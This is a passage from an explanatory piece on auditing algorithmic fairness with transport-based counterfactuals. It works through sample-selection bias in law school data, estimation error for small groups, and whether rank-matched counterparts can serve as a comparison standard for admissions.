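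In another experiment, on the length of prison sentences for drug offenders in the United States, the ordinary predictor gave non-white offenders much longer predicted sentences than white offenders, while the robust predictor gave both groups similar ones. This shows that the method changes predictions in the intended direction, but not that it removes exactly the unfair part, because the true effects are unknown. The bounds also apply to averages, so they don't determine any individual's counterfactual.

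### People missing from the data

The groups in a dataset can also differ from the groups we want to compare because some people are missing. The law school data, for example, include only students who entered law school.

Suppose grades in the whole population are 40, 50 or 60 in group 0 and 50, 60 or 70 in group 1, all equally common. Being in group 1 rather than group 0 adds 10 points to everyone's grade. If law schools admit only people with grades of at least 60, the data contain only 60s for group 0 and equal numbers of 60s and 70s for group 1.

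| Person in the data | Causal counterpart | Transport counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, grades of 60 | 70 | 60 or 70, equally likely |
| Group 1, grades of 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Group 1, grades of 60 | 50 | 60 |

The average gap in the data is 5 points instead of 10. Transport also pairs the group 1 student who has a 60 with a real group 0 student who also has a 60. In group 0, the first student would have had a 50 and would not have been admitted, so no method that matches people only within the data can find this counterpart.

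Selection is harmless here if it depends only on the background variable. If law schools required a score of 50 from group 0 and 60 from group 1, they would admit people with the same background values from both groups, and transport would correctly add 10 points. An auditor therefore needs to know how people entered the dataset. The auditor can include records of rejected applicants if they exist, or otherwise repeat the analysis under different assumptions about who is missing.

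### Small groups and thin overlap

Even if all the causal assumptions are correct, the counterparts are only estimates. For a single mediator and two groups with n0 and n1 members, the general formula of Balakrishnan and colleagues leads to an approximate standard error of

√(u(1 − u)·(1/n0 + 1/n1)) / f1(m'),

where u is the person's rank and f1(m') is the density of group 1 at the counterpart's value m'. Where group 1 has few members, the density is low and the error is large.

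If group 0 has 100 people, group 1 has 1,000 and grades have a standard deviation of 5, the 95% interval for a counterpart's grades is about ±1.3 points at the median, ±1.8 at the 90th percentile and ±3.8 at the 99th. If only 10 people in one group and 100 in the other have similar grades, the interval for the next mediator is ±4.1 points even at the median, assuming the same spread.

Thin overlap is a separate problem that arises when an analyst adjusts for common causes that the data do record. Suppose only 2% of the people in a neighbourhood belong to group 1. To estimate what grades all the residents would have in group 1, the analyst has to let each of these people represent 50 residents, so one unusual person can change the result considerably. If nobody there belongs to group 1, the data provide no estimate without further assumptions.

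Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by simulating 1,000 people, each of whom received one dose of a treatment. They estimated how five of them would have responded to other doses. The 90% confidence bands were very wide except for people with moderate doses and small outcomes.

An auditor can resample both groups, recompute the counterparts each time, and see which decisions change in nearly every sample. The resulting intervals cover only sampling error. More data narrows them, but it does not remove the ranges of results that come from assuming different values of ρ, different hidden causes or a reversed causal arrow.

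### Transport counterparts as a comparison standard

One defence of transport is that its counterparts could define whom an institution ought to treat alike, even if they aren't counterfactuals. De Lara and Ganassali give the example of a PhD programme choosing between students from two equivalent institutions with different grade distributions. If the differences come from the institutions, not the students, a student in the top 5% of one should have the same chance of admission as a student in the top 5% of the other.

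For a single measure such as grades, this is a clear standard that anyone can check. But the condition attached to it is a causal claim. When one institution has higher grades, comparing ranks corrects for the difference if the institution marks generously, but puts its students at a disadvantage if it admits better-prepared students. The two grade distributions can be the same in both cases.

A programme could instead adopt the standard regardless of why grades differ, on the principle that students should be judged against people who had similar opportunities. It would then have to accept that a student's counterpart depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the median applicant in group 0 has a counterpart in group 1 with grades of 60. If group 1 then grows by half and all the newcomers have grades below 50, the counterpart's grades fall to 56.6. The arrival of other applicants would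 not change a causal counterfactual. The change makes sense for a comparison of relative standing, but the programme would have to decide which applicants to include.

The standard is harder to defend when there are several features. Sequential transport at least allows the explanation that the counterpart has the same rank in grades, and the same rank in test marks among people with the corresponding grades. But the order of the features would be a convention, and a different order would produce different counterparts. With joint optimal transport, one can tell an applicant only that the pairing minimises the total movement across everyone in the data, measured in the chosen units. This criterion is explicit, but it gives the applicant no reason why this particular person is the right comparison.

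Without a causal reading, the standard supports only weaker conclusions. A company that treats every pair alike can say that it gives the same decision to people with the same relative standing, but not that a rejected woman would also have been rejected if she had been a man. FlipTest can identify applicants whose cases deserve a closer look, but being in the flipset is not evidence on its own that an applicant suffered discrimination.
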